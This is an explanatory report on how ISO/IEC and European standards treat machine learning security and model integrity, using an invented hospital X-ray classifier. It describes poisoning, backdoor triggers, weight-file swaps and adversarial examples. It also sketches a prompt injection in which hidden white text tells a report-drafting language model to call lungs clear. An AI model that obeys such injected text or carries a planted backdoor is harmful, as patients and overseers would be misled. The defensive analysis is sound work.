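# ISO standards for machine learning security and the validation of model integrity

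## Standards bodies, kinds of standard and the parts of a machine learning system

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. The result is a model, which consists of a fixed calculation and a large set of numbers called model weights. The weights determine how the calculation turns an input (an X-ray, a sentence) into an output (a diagnosis, a translation). A machine learning system has the security problems of any other software, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers. It also has some of its own, because anyone who can alter the examples or the weights can change what the model does without changing the code.

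In October 2026 ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards organisations, published ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems. European and US bodies have published related work. Much of this work relates to model integrity, meaning whether a model is the one its users think it is and whether it behaves as it should. How much a standard can help with integrity depends partly on who writes it, what kind of document it is, and at what stage of a model's life someone could interfere with the model.

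### ISO, IEC and the committees that share the subject

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have countries as members, each represented by one national body that casts the country's vote. In ISO, for example, DIN represents Germany and ANSI the United States. The people who draft the standards are mostly experts from companies, universities and government agencies, who take part through their national bodies. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives sets out the procedures for this work, and the 2026 edition is the first to give both organisations a single set of rules (ISO/IEC, 2026). That edition takes effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026).

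An ISO or IEC standard has no legal force of its own, and neither organisation checks whether companies follow it. Contracts and laws can make it binding. A hospital, for example, can require in a purchase contract that its software supplier conform to a named standard. A legislature can refer to a standard in a law, or give some legal advantage to firms that follow it. International trade rules have a weaker effect. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments that regulate a product should normally start from the relevant international standard if one exists.

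ISO and IEC both work on information technology, so they run a joint technical committee for it, ISO/IEC JTC 1, in which each country again has one vote. JTC 1 divides its work among subcommittees, two of which are relevant to this report.

SC 27 handles information security, cybersecurity and privacy. It dates from 1990, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) counted 55 participating countries, 39 observers and 257 publications in August 2026. Its five working groups cover security management systems, cryptography, security evaluation and testing, security controls, and identity and privacy. Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security in an organisation. The formal scope in DIN's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 "Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection"* includes mechanisms that protect the integrity of information, and that wording covers a file of model weights.

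SC 42 handles artificial intelligence and is much younger, created in 2017 according to ISO. *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach*, by SC 42's chair (Diab, 2024), reports 25 published documents and 35 active projects. They range from basic terminology through data quality to the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. A joint group with the software engineering subcommittee works on testing.

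The work of SC 27 and SC 42 overlaps more than their titles suggest. Tampering with training data belongs to both, because it is an attack on information that shows up as bad classification. Other questions seem easier to assign, such as whether someone has swapped a model file (SC 27) or whether the model classifies images reliably (SC 42). SC 42's working group on trustworthiness includes security in its work, and SC 27 also covers AI security. The two subcommittees have access to each other's documents, and in early 2024 SC 42 also had a special group for closer liaison with SC 27, as Diab recorded. That arrangement seems sensible, but a reader who looks at only one subcommittee's catalogue will miss part of the subject.

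CEN and CENELEC, usually written CEN-CENELEC, are associations of European national bodies that write European standards, including some that the European Commission requests to support EU law. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, also writes European standards, but companies, universities and public authorities can join it directly. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Its AI publications are mostly guidance that is voluntary for private organisations.

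### What kind of document it is

ISO treats International Standards as its core product, but it also publishes several other types of document. People call almost all of them "ISO standards", despite some large differences between the types. Two of the other types come up often in AI.

A committee can publish a Technical Specification when a subject is still developing, or when it wants to publish a draft that did not become an International Standard. A Technical Specification may contain requirements, and committees can publish competing specifications with different technical solutions as long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard. A Technical Report contains only information, such as a survey of the state of the art or the reasoning behind a requirement in another document. The Directives do not allow it to contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. The cover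 of a Technical Specification has "ISO/IEC TS" before the number and that of a Technical Report has "ISO/IEC TR", while an International Standard has neither "TS" nor "TR".

Inside the document, single words carry the weight. Take an invented provision:

- The operator **shall** record every change to the model in service, with the date and the name of the person who approved it.
- The operator **should** record every change to the model in service, with the date and the name of the person who approved it.

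Suppose a hospital updated a model and kept no record. If the provision on record-keeping uses "shall", it is a requirement, and the hospital does not conform to the standard, however well the model works. If it uses "should", it is guidance, and the hospital can decide that its supplier's records are good enough, keep none of its own, and still conform. Nobody can fail an audit against a "should" alone, but a buyer can turn guidance into an obligation by copying it into a contract, and a court might ask why a firm ignored widely known advice.

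The type of an ISO document does not determine whether its provisions are requirements or guidance, so readers have to check the type and the wording separately. An International Standard can consist entirely of guidance, and a Technical Specification can contain many requirements, expressed with "shall".

Standards also differ in what they apply to. ISO/IEC define a management system as the set of connected elements with which an organisation sets policies and objectives and runs the processes to achieve them, so a management system standard governs an organisation. ISO/IEC 27001 is the management system standard for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in December 2023, is the one for AI. Standards of this type can contain requirements or guidance. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements, and ISO/IEC 27003 gives guidance on how to put them into practice.

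Product standards and test method standards apply to things. *Types of standards*, a short guide from the Estonian standards body EVS, says that a product standard specifies the requirements a product or group of products must meet to be fit for its purpose. It says that a testing standard describes how to test, sometimes including the sampling, the statistics and the order of the tests.

For a model that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays, the three might contain provisions like these (all invented):

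| Kind of standard | Applies to | Example of a provision |
|---|---|---|
| Management system standard | The company that supplies the model | The company shall assess the risks of each AI system and name a person responsible for them. |
| Product standard | The model | The model shall detect at least 95% of collapsed lungs in the test. |
| Test method standard | The way of testing | The tester shall draw at least 1,000 X-rays at random from hospitals that supplied no training data. |

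The product provision needs the test method, because 95% on an easy set of images may be worse than 85% on a hard one. The test method alone doesn't determine what score is acceptable. SC 42 has also worked on test methods. In October 2022 it published a document on assessing the classification performance of machine learning models because, according to Diab, no internationally agreed norms for this existed.

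ISO and IEC keep management system provisions separate from the other kinds. Under their Directives, a management system standard may not contain specifications, test methods or performance levels for an organisation's products or services. A company can therefore meet every requirement of such a standard without its models having to pass any test set by the standard. The company's own processes may include good tests, and an auditor may ask to see them, but the pass mark has to come from outside the standard.

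### One model from data to update

SC 42's standard ISO/IEC 5338 covers the processes in the life cycle of an AI system, but a simpler sequence of six stages is enough to show where an attacker could act. In an invented example, a hospital buys an image classifier, a model that sorts images into categories, from the company that built it (the supplier). The classifier gives each chest X-ray a score for signs of a collapsed lung, and X-rays with a high score go to the top of the radiologists' queue.

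**Data collection.** The supplier gathers 200,000 chest X-rays from a dozen other hospitals and pays radiologists to label each one "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". Many people handle this data before training starts, and any of them could change it. Data poisoning means manipulating training data to change a model's behaviour. For instance, someone at a labelling firm could mark small collapsed lungs as healthy in all images from one make of scanner. The classifier would then tend to miss small collapsed lungs in images from that scanner.

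**Training.** The classifier has 25 million weights. The supplier downloads a public model that others have trained on everyday photographs and starts from its weights instead of random ones. The training program takes a small batch of X-rays, computes a score between 0 and 1 for each, compares the scores with the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The supplier then measures the accuracy on X-rays that it has kept out of training.

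An attacker could work through the public model, the software libraries or access to the training machines. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a small white square in the corner of the image might force the score to zero. The supplier's test images contain no white squares, so the measured accuracy looks normal. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning data or by directly changing the weights or the training program.

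**Release as a file.** The supplier saves the model's 25 million weights, at four bytes each, in a file of about 100 megabytes. An accompanying configuration specifies how to scale the images before they enter the model and the threshold, here 0.6, above which an X-ray moves up the queue. An intruder on the supplier's download server could replace the weights file with another of the same name and size. Some common model file formats can also carry program code that runs when someone opens the file, which could give the intruder control of the hospital's computer as well as its classifier.

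The file is also a target for theft. Model theft means obtaining a model without permission, either by copying its weights or by sending it enough queries to train an imitation on its answers.

**Deployment.** The hospital's technicians load the file into serving software, the program that receives X-rays, runs the model on them and passes on the scores. An attacker at this stage could suppress most of the alerts without changing the weights, by raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.95. The 100-megabyte file would still match the supplier's original exactly. Alternatively, the supplier runs the classifier in its own data centre and the hospital sends images over the network. The hospital never holds the file and has to rely on the supplier for any evidence about which model produced the scores.

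**Use.** Once the classifier is running, anyone who controls an input has some influence over the output. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model get it wrong. The classifier computes a score *f*(*x*, *w*) from an image *x* and weights *w*, and the attacker looks for a small change *d* such that *f*(*x*, *w*) is above the threshold but *f*(*x* + *d*, *w*) is below it. An attacker who has a copy of the weights can calculate which pixels to change. An attacker without them has to experiment with queries or practise on a similar model. Neither method changes the weights, the software or the configuration, so checking those three would not reveal the attack.

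The image classifier takes no written instructions, but if the supplier added a language model to draft a report from the classifier's score and the patient's referral letter, an attacker could attempt prompt injection. This means placing text in a language model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. For example, the attacker could add a line of white type to the letter's white background, telling the model to describe the lungs as clear.

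**Update.** After a year the hospital buys new scanners. Their images look slightly different, and the classifier's accuracy drops without any attack. The supplier collects new X-rays, adds corrections entered by the hospital's radiologists, and trains a second version. Every opportunity for attack from the earlier stages returns, and anybody who can enter corrections at the hospital can now influence the training data too. Nearly all of the model's 25 million weights also change, as expected after retraining. The hospital therefore cannot treat every change as a sign of tampering, and needs a way to tell the supplier's update from an intruder's.

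## What "model integrity" and "validation" mean

Before the hospital can tell its supplier's update from an intruder's, it needs to know what counts as an intact model. ISO and IEC wrote their definition of integrity for information in general. The 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, the overview standard for information security management, defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". The final draft of the current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Information security management systems — Overview*, has the same wording. The definition very probably survived into the edition published in July 2026, because the draft contained 12 definitions and IsecT, a security consultancy, counts 12 in the published text (*Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published*, 2026). The new edition dropped 65 others. ISO (2026) describes it as an overview of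 concepts that no longer acts mainly as a terminology document, so it is unlikely to include a special definition for models.

The definition works well for a patient record, where a date of birth is accurate if it matches the real one and the record is complete if no entry is missing. It is harder to apply to a model weight of 0.0371, which doesn't describe a fact about the world. Calling that weight accurate could mean that it matches the number the supplier released, that it came from a training run nobody interfered with, or that the model containing it gives correct answers. Completeness is also ambiguous, because a weights file can have every byte and still lack the configuration without which the model's scores mean little. The definition doesn't specify which of these meanings applies, and a model can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

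ISO standards also use the phrase "integrity level" for a separate idea. iTeh's *Systems and software engineering*, a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, connects integrity levels with risk analysis. Roughly, the levels grade how strictly a system must keep a risk within limits, whether or not anyone has altered it.

### Four kinds of integrity

Splitting the word into four removes most of the ambiguity.

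| Kind | What it claims | How it can fail while the other three hold |
|---|---|---|
| File integrity | The stored model is unchanged since its developer released it. | A disk fault alters a comment in the stored file after the serving software has loaded the weights into memory. |
| Serving integrity | The model answering requests is the approved version with the approved configuration. | A technician moves the threshold from 0.60 to 0.61 without approval, and the classifier still meets its specification. |
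| Training integrity | Nobody tampered with the data, components or process that produced the weights. | An attacker mislabels 10 of the 200,000 X-rays, and it happens to make no difference to the classifier's behaviour. |
| Behavioural integrity | The model does what its specification says and has no planted or otherwise unwanted behaviour. | The supplier gathered too few X-rays of children, and the classifier misses their collapsed lungs. |

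Each of the four kinds of integrity can fail while the other three hold, because they are claims about different things. File integrity means that the stored file matches the released one, and serving integrity means that the running weights and configuration match the approved ones. Both are claims about things that exist now, while training integrity is a claim about the past. Behavioural integrity is a claim about every input the model might receive, and there are far too many to try. A greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with 256 shades per pixel can take 256^1,000,000 forms.

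The most common mistake is to infer training or behavioural integrity from file integrity. A digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since. Suppose someone at the labelling firm poisons the X-rays. The supplier trains on them, measures good accuracy, and signs the model file in good faith. The hospital's signature check succeeds because the file hasn't changed since it was signed, even though the weights were already poisoned.

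If the hospital approved exactly the file that the supplier released, and the weights in service are identical to the approved ones, then the file was intact when the software loaded it. The first condition matters because a hospital that downloads a swapped file and approves it without checking will still have serving integrity, but for the intruder's model.

File and serving integrity are still valuable because they help show that the supplier's test results apply to the hospital's classifier. The supplier tests the classifier in its own laboratory, and those results apply at the hospital only if it runs the same weights with the same configuration on similar patients.

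### Verification, validation and validation data

"Validation" has at least two technical meanings, and the machine learning one is almost the reverse of what a buyer would expect.

The general meaning of "validation" comes from quality management. The 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the vocabulary of that field, distinguished validation from verification. Verification uses objective evidence to confirm that something meets specified requirements, and validation uses it to confirm that the requirements for a particular intended use are met. ISO (2026) has since replaced that edition and modified some of its definitions, but engineers in many fields draw the same distinction.

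Suppose the hospital's contract requires the classifier to detect at least 95% of collapsed lungs in an agreed test. The classifier detects 96%, so it passes verification. The hospital then uses it in the emergency department, where many patients lie on their backs. When a patient is lying down, air from a collapsed lung gathers in a different place and is harder to see. If the test contained only X-rays of standing patients, the classifier may still be unfit for this use.

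The purchasing department could have avoided this by writing the emergency department into the specification. The draft of ISO/IEC 27000 defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements, and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". Assessors therefore check only the needs that someone has written down, however obvious the others look afterwards.

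In machine learning, developers use "validation data" while building a model. The draft European standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is meant to support the cybersecurity rules in the EU's AI Act and takes its definition of the term from the Act. Under that definition, developers use validation data to evaluate a trained system and to tune its settings and learning process. They use "testing data" for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market.

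The difference between validation and testing data affects the reported accuracy. Suppose the supplier trains twenty versions of the classifier with different settings, each of which would be right on 90% of all X-rays, and scores them on 500 validation X-rays. Chance alone will give the scores a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. If we treat the scores as independent, the best of the twenty will average about 92.5%. The supplier keeps that version, but about 2.5 points of its score are luck, and fresh testing data would bring the figure back to about 90%. A buyer who reads "validated at 92.5%" in a brochure should therefore ask whether the figure comes from validation or testing data.

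"Model integrity validation" can now be broken down into tasks:

- For file integrity, someone compares the stored file with the developer's release. The answer is yes or no.
- For serving integrity, someone compares what is running with a list of approved versions and configurations. This needs such a list, and evidence from the machine about what it is running.
- For training integrity, someone examines records of the data, the components and the training process. Good records with no sign of tampering make tampering less likely, but no test of the finished model can prove that it never happened.
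- For behavioural integrity, someone tests the model against its specification, tries it out in its intended use, and looks for planted behaviour. The search for planted behaviour has no natural end, because the searcher doesn't know the trigger.

Under ISO 9000's definitions, the first three tasks and the test against the specification are verification, and only the trial in the intended use is validation. The phrase "model integrity validation" is therefore slightly misleading, because most of the work it describes is verification. A standard that used the phrase would need to list which of the tasks it covered.

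### Five cases

The hospital wants to run the classifier on a cheaper computer, so a technician compresses it by storing each weight in one byte instead of four, which shrinks the file from 100 megabytes to 25. The file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its bytes, no longer matches the supplier's. But in a trial on 10,000 X-rays, no score moves by more than 0.01. Since the threshold is 0.6, only X-rays that originally scored within 0.01 of it could have changed place in the queue.

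File integrity has failed because this isn't the file the supplier released. If the supplier had made the compressed copy and released it as a separate version, the same 25-megabyte file would pass. Serving integrity depends on whether the hospital approved the copy. Behavioural integrity is probably intact, but the trial doesn't confirm this, because whoever compresses a model could plant a backdoor, and similar scores on ordinary X-rays would not reveal it.

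File integrity should require an exact match, even though this rejects some harmless copies. An exact comparison takes little compute and gives the same result whoever runs it. Accepting copies that are "close enough" would require tests and a tolerance, which already belong to behavioural integrity.

**A silent update.** Now suppose the supplier runs the classifier in its own data centre and replaces version 1 with version 2 without telling anyone. Version 2's file is exactly the one the supplier released, and nobody tampered with the training. Version 2 might find 96% of collapsed lungs overall, up from 94%, but only 81% on images from portable scanners, down from 92%.

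Whether serving integrity holds depends on who approves the model. It holds if the supplier's approval counts, since the supplier approved version 2, but not if the hospital's does, since the hospital approved version 1. The hospital's tests of version 1 no longer describe the service it is paying for. The definition of serving integrity is incomplete until a contract or standard names the approver. The contract or standard must also require notice of updates, because the hospital can't approve an update it doesn't know about.

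The supplier has added a language model that drafts reports. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before each input, includes a sentence telling it to call any score between 0.4 and 0.6 uncertain. Someone deletes that sentence. The weights still match their hash, but the reports now describe lungs with borderline scores as clear.

This is a failure of serving integrity if "configuration" includes the prompt. In CEN-CENELEC's draft, configuration covers parameters, system prompts, and execution and integration settings that influence the model's behaviour. But the draft also lists system prompts as an example of inference data, the data a model receives while in use. An operator who followed only the definition of inference data might treat the prompt as another input and leave it out of the approved configuration. The wider definition of configuration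 is safer here because a single edit to the prompt affects every report.

**A poisoned document store.** The language model drafts its reports using passages it looks up in the hospital's clinical guidelines. An attacker edits one guideline so that it advises no follow-up for small collapsed lungs, and the model repeats the advice. The weights, the system prompt and everything used in training are unchanged.

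CEN-CENELEC counts this as data poisoning because its definition covers data used during inference or retrieval as well as training data. On the narrower definition, which covers only data that a model learns from, it is a different attack, and training integrity holds. It is unclear whether serving integrity holds. The hospital could put the guidelines on the list of approved components, but staff revise them every week, and each revision would then need approval.

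Behavioural integrity is also hard to apply here. If the specification requires an accurate summary of the guidelines, the model has met it, but the report is still dangerous. The fault lies in the system around the model, so a check confined to the model will miss it. The older definition in ISO/IEC 27000 fits this case best, because a guideline is ordinary information and the edited one is inaccurate.

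Suppose the labelling firm's instruction sheet told radiologists, by mistake, to mark small collapsed lungs as healthy in images from one make of scanner, and they followed it. An attacker who poisoned the data could have produced the same labels. If the supplier trained the model with the same program and the same random choices, the weights could be identical in both cases.

File integrity and serving integrity hold, and so does training integrity, because nobody tampered with anything. Behavioural integrity fails just as it would after the attack, so nobody could tell from examining the finished model whether the cause was a mistake or deliberate tampering.

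### Whether security needs an attacker

The last case, the faulty instruction sheet, involves no malice and so falls outside the definition of cybersecurity in prEN 18282. There, CEN-CENELEC define cybersecurity for AI systems as the activities needed to make a system resilient against attempts to alter its use, behaviour or performance, or to compromise its security properties, by "malicious third parties exploiting the system's vulnerabilities". The wording comes from a recital of the AI Act. The definition might also exclude an employee of the supplier who poisoned the data on purpose, since an employee is hardly a third party.

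The draft isn't consistent about this. It defines a cybersecurity incident as an event or series of events that compromises or could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its assets. The definition doesn't require an attacker, and it uses "integrity" in the ISO/IEC 27000 sense. Wrongly labelled training data is inaccurate, so a labelling mistake seems to count as a cybersecurity incident, even though cybersecurity doesn't have to prevent it. The introduction refers to "unauthorized" third parties instead of malicious ones, which would include a well-meaning contractor who changed a setting without permission. The draft also has a subclause of measures for "model flaws", next to those for poisoning and evasion. The introduction mentions the exploitation of such flaws, which suggests that CEN-CENELEC meant flaws that an attacker could use. CEN-CENELEC sent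 the draft out for comment in May 2026 and can still change it.

ISO/IEC 27090 has a similar focus, according to *ISO/IEC 27090* by one consultancy, IsecT. IsecT criticises the standard for dealing mainly with deliberate attacks and largely disregarding design flaws, bugs and other accidents, as well as threats from inside the organisations that build and use AI.

A good argument for the narrow scope is that attackers choose their inputs, so testing for attacks requires different methods from estimating how often accidents happen. If a tester draws 30,000 X-rays at random and the classifier handles all of them correctly, the tester can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 such images. That may be good enough for accidents, but it doesn't protect against someone who knows which image makes the classifier fail and can submit it every time. Security specialists have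 to work out what an intelligent opponent would do next, and a standard that also covered labelling mistakes, worn-out scanners and unrepresentative data would leave them less room for that work.

The narrow scope also avoids duplication. CEN-CENELEC intend prEN 18282 for use alongside other European standards under the AI Act, and note that it doesn't replace requirements such as those on data governance and human oversight. Two standards with separate rules for labelling could easily contradict each other.

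The opposing argument is that a patient suffers the same harm whether the labels were wrong through malice or carelessness. The hospital doesn't know the cause at first either. It sees only that radiologists keep finding collapsed lungs at the bottom of the queue. It has to take the classifier out of service, return to an earlier version and find out which patients were affected before anyone can say whether there was an attacker. If a procedure applied only to attacks, the hospital wouldn't know whether to start it.

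Information security includes threats that involve no attacker. The draft of ISO/IEC 27000 lists human errors, fire, flood and climate change among the sources of threats, together with espionage and sabotage. A company that loses its customer records in a flood has an information security problem. It would be strange to exclude mislabelled training data just because the information ended up in a model.

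Someone can also exploit a flaw that began as an honest mistake. For example, a person who learns that the classifier overlooks small collapsed lungs on one make of scanner can take advantage of this without having caused it. A definition based on malice doesn't separate the cause of a flaw from its use.

An assurance case can accommodate both sides. It is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. iTeh lists safety, security and quality teams among those that can share the vocabulary of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1 when they build one. The claim might be that the classifier finds 95% of collapsed lungs on every make of scanner in the hospital. The security team would supply evidence about tampering, the quality team would supply evidence about labels, and a gap in either would weaken the argument.

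On balance, limiting a standard to attacks seems right for testing but wrong for detection and response. Testing against an attacker differs from testing for accidental faults, so it deserves its own document. But noticing that a model has gone wrong and withdrawing it are the same job whatever the cause. The name of such a standard can also mislead buyers. If a supplier advertises "validated model integrity" based on it, a hospital will reasonably assume that somebody checked the labels for accidental errors, which the standard doesn't cover.

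## What ISO/IEC standards say about machine learning security

ISO/IEC 27090 covers attacks on AI systems in more detail than other ISO/IEC standards, but it very probably contains no requirements. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 contain requirements that auditors check companies against, but neither explains how to attack or defend a model. A hospital that wants its supplier to protect an X-ray classifier will need both detailed guidance on attacks and a standard that auditors can check the supplier against.

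### ISO/IEC 27090 on attacks

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026, according to *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), the catalogue entry from ISS, Serbia's national standards body. The standard covers security threats and compromises specific to AI systems throughout their life cycle. It applies to organisations of every type and size that develop or use AI, including both the supplier and the hospital.

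The word "specific" excludes most ordinary computer crime. Stealing a technician's password, for example, threatens the payroll system as well as the classifier. For such threats, ISO notes in its abstract only that established cybersecurity practices remain essential.

ISO sells the text, and DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) lists the final draft from €233.60. The scope, the abstract and the list of clauses and annexes are free to read. The contents of the clauses are public only through a few quoted sentences and secondary descriptions, mainly by the consultancy IsecT. These sources are good evidence of which attacks the standard covers, but much weaker evidence of its advice on each one.

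ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a post on IsecT's website, describes the final draft of the standard. It quotes the opening of Clause 5, "Application of information security": "Attacks on AI systems can occur throughout the AI system life cycle". Clause 6 sets out the types of compromise. IsecT counts at least a dozen, including data and model poisoning, evasion (the use of adversarial examples), model theft and prompt injection. Two others expose the training data. Membership inference reveals whether a particular person's record was in it, and model inversion reconstructs parts of it from the model's answers.

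The standard spends about a page on each attack, describing the attack, its possible consequences for the organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it. The following example, which is not from the standard, applies this pattern to data poisoning of the X-ray classifier. Someone at the labelling firm marks small collapsed lungs as healthy. Patients wait too long for treatment, and the supplier has to withdraw the product. The supplier could detect the attack by having a second radiologist relabel a random sample of the X-rays, and prevent it by having two firms label every image independently.

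A security manager could learn from a page like this what to worry about, but not how to test for it. Suppose the attacker mislabels 200 of the 200,000 X-rays and the second radiologist checks 1,000. The chance that the sample contains none of the 200 is about 0.999^1000, or 37%. If one turns up, it will look like an ordinary mistake. A test standard would have to specify the sample size and how many disagreements should cause alarm.

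Clause 7 covers mitigations and how they interact with the threats and with each other. For example, if the supplier rounds the classifier's scores to one decimal place, a thief who trains an imitation on them learns less from each query. But rounding also hides small shifts in score that the hospital might have used to detect that someone had changed the model.

#### Poisoning and tampering

IsecT lists model poisoning together with data poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model itself, for instance by editing its weights, rather than the data it learns from. The standard therefore covers at least some tampering with models. The public descriptions don't show whether it recommends any particular check, such as comparing a file's hash with the developer's.

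A free guide to AI threats and controls offers some clues about what ISO/IEC 27090 contains. It is maintained by OWASP, an open community that writes guidance on software security, and now runs to 383 pages. In an earlier edition, *AI Exchange*, OWASP said that it had contributed 70 pages to the standard. Van der Veer (2024) listed both projects among his work in *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls*. OWASP's *Development-time threats* uses "poisoning" for manipulation of a model's behaviour through its data, code, configuration or parameters, so a changed threshold could count. OWASP's *General controls* also recommends honeypots, which are fake assets deliberately left exposed. The supplier could put a fake weights file on its server to detect anyone who opened it. It is unclear how much of OWASP's contribution survived the committee's drafting, so the guide is at best a rough substitute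 for the standard.

The annexes probably help with the cases that clause 6 handles least well. Annex A maps attacks to life cycle stages and assets, so the supplier could look up which attacks threaten a model file after release. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks. The intruder's swap of the weights file on the download server seems to belong there, because swapping files is an old attack and only its effect on diagnoses is new.

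Annex C is about federated machine learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. For example, each hospital in a group trains the model on its own X-rays and sends only the resulting weight changes to a coordinator, who combines them. This protects patients' privacy, but the coordinator can't inspect the X-rays behind a suspicious change, so one dishonest hospital could poison the shared model.

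#### Guidance only

The public evidence suggests that ISO/IEC 27090 is an International Standard that gives guidance. ISO's abstract uses that word, and a notice on IsecT's website, ISO27001security, quotes the published text as aiming to identify "recommended measures". The paper *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also classifies the standard as guidance, and says that following it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act or with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. The published title no longer begins "Guidance for", as earlier drafts did, but nothing else suggests that the standard has stopped being guidance.

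A supplier that advertised its classifier as "conforming to ISO/IEC 27090" would therefore be claiming very little, so the hospital would do better to write the measures it cares about into the contract.

### A model as information in ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002

ISO/IEC 27001 covers machine learning models, although it does not mention them. It requires an organisation to define the scope of its security management system, assess the risks to information within that scope, choose controls to treat them, and check through internal audits that the system works. The survey *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) includes intellectual property among the assets that the standard protects, and the weights of a commercial model are intellectual property. If a supplier's management system covers its model development, the supplier has to consider the risk that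 somebody alters the weights.

An annex to ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 controls. An organisation doesn't have to adopt them all, but it must compare its own choices with the list and justify each omission in a Statement of Applicability. ISO/IEC 27002 covers the same 93 controls and adds guidance on how to implement them.

Several of these controls would help against the attacks on the X-ray classifier. Access control makes it harder for an intruder to replace the weights file. The configuration management control requires organisations to document, monitor and review their software configurations, which should expose a threshold that has been changed from 0.6 to 0.95. Change management applies when the supplier releases a second version. The controls on supplier relationships apply to the labelling firm, and those on staff screening and separation of duties address dishonest employees.

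None of this requires the supplier to do anything specific to models. The control on cryptography, for instance, requires rules for using cryptography effectively, but doesn't require a digital signature on a weights file. If the supplier's risk assessment includes the risk of someone swapping that file, an auditor can ask why it isn't signed. But if the supplier missed the risk, an auditor without machine learning experience may miss it too. The hospital should also read the scope on the supplier's certificate, since the supplier can exclude the team that trains the models.

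Software companies often protect their development computers less strictly than their live systems, because developers can work with made-up data. A useful X-ray classifier, however, has to be trained on real X-rays. OWASP therefore recommends extending data protection from the live system to the development environment. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to secure its development environment, but the company has to work out for itself that this environment now holds patient data and that someone could alter the product by altering that data.

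The 93 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001:2022 offer almost no protection against adversarial examples, because the attacker doesn't need unauthorised access. A company can include the risk in its risk assessment, but it will have to find defences elsewhere.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the method of ISO/IEC 27001, a cycle usually called Plan-Do-Check-Act, to AI. The supplier sets an AI policy, assesses risks and chooses controls. It then puts the controls into operation, checks them through monitoring and internal audits, and corrects any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the supplier has to justify any it leaves out, as with ISO/IEC 27001.

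Some of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 are directly relevant to model integrity. One requires a documented process for recording where data came from, which would help an investigator trace a bad label to the labelling firm. Another requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate an AI system. Others cover event logs and the monitoring of systems in operation. The standard also requires an assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals and society, whereas a risk assessment under ISO/IEC 27001 starts from the organisation's information. The ISO/IEC 42001 assessment clearly covers possible harm to a patient whose collapsed lung goes unnoticed, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

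Another benefit is continuity. At many companies, red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, depends on one or two enthusiasts. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends building it into the management system so that it continues when staff leave or the company changes vendors. Companies that already run an ISO management system can reuse their audit calendars, document control and supplier assessments.

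ISO/IEC 42001 contributes less to security in the narrow sense. OWASP notes that the standard's guidance on development data mentions the security risks to that data only briefly. A supplier certified only to ISO/IEC 42001 may keep good records of where its X-rays came from but poorly protect the server that holds them. According to ISO, a document with more detailed advice on implementing the standard, ISO/IEC 42003, was at an early stage in June 2026.

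### ISO/IEC 27091 on privacy

ISO/IEC 27091 gives guidance on privacy risks in AI systems and machine learning models. It hasn't been published yet. ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27091* (2026) dates the registration of the final draft to 13 July 2026, and ISO lists it as in the approval phase.

ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091* describes the draft standard as it stood in December 2025. The draft had separate clauses on analysing privacy risks, attacks that threaten the privacy of models, and building privacy into the life cycle. The attacks included membership inference, model inversion, poisoning and the extraction of training data, so the draft overlapped with ISO/IEC 27090. It also listed insider risk, which IsecT finds largely missing from ISO/IEC 27090. The suggested controls included limiting access, removing names from data, and filtering a model's inputs and outputs.

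The standard will probably matter less for integrity than for confidentiality, but it could affect integrity when people withdraw consent for the use of their data in training. IsecT complained that the draft didn't adequately address such withdrawals. If 500 patients withdrew consent, the supplier might have to retrain the classifier without their X-rays, and the hospital would need to approve the result as a new version.

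### The documents compared

SC 42 has also published or drafted narrower documents relevant to model integrity. ISO/IEC 42005 covers assessing the impact of AI systems on people. ISO/IEC 5259-3 covers data quality management, ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers using mathematical proof to assess the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 24970 covers event logging. A draft Technical Specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, covers verification and validation.

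The table gives the status of SC 42's drafts as of June 2026. Its last column shows where a document could help, even if the document doesn't require a check.

| Document | Status | Requirements or guidance | Applies to | Kinds of integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001, security management | Published October 2022 | Requirements | Organisation | File and serving; training in part |
| ISO/IEC 27002, security controls | Published February 2022 | Guidance | Organisation | File and serving; training in part |
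| ISO/IEC 27090, attacks on AI systems | Published October 2026 | Guidance | Organisation, for its AI systems | Training and behavioural, for attacks; probably also file and serving |
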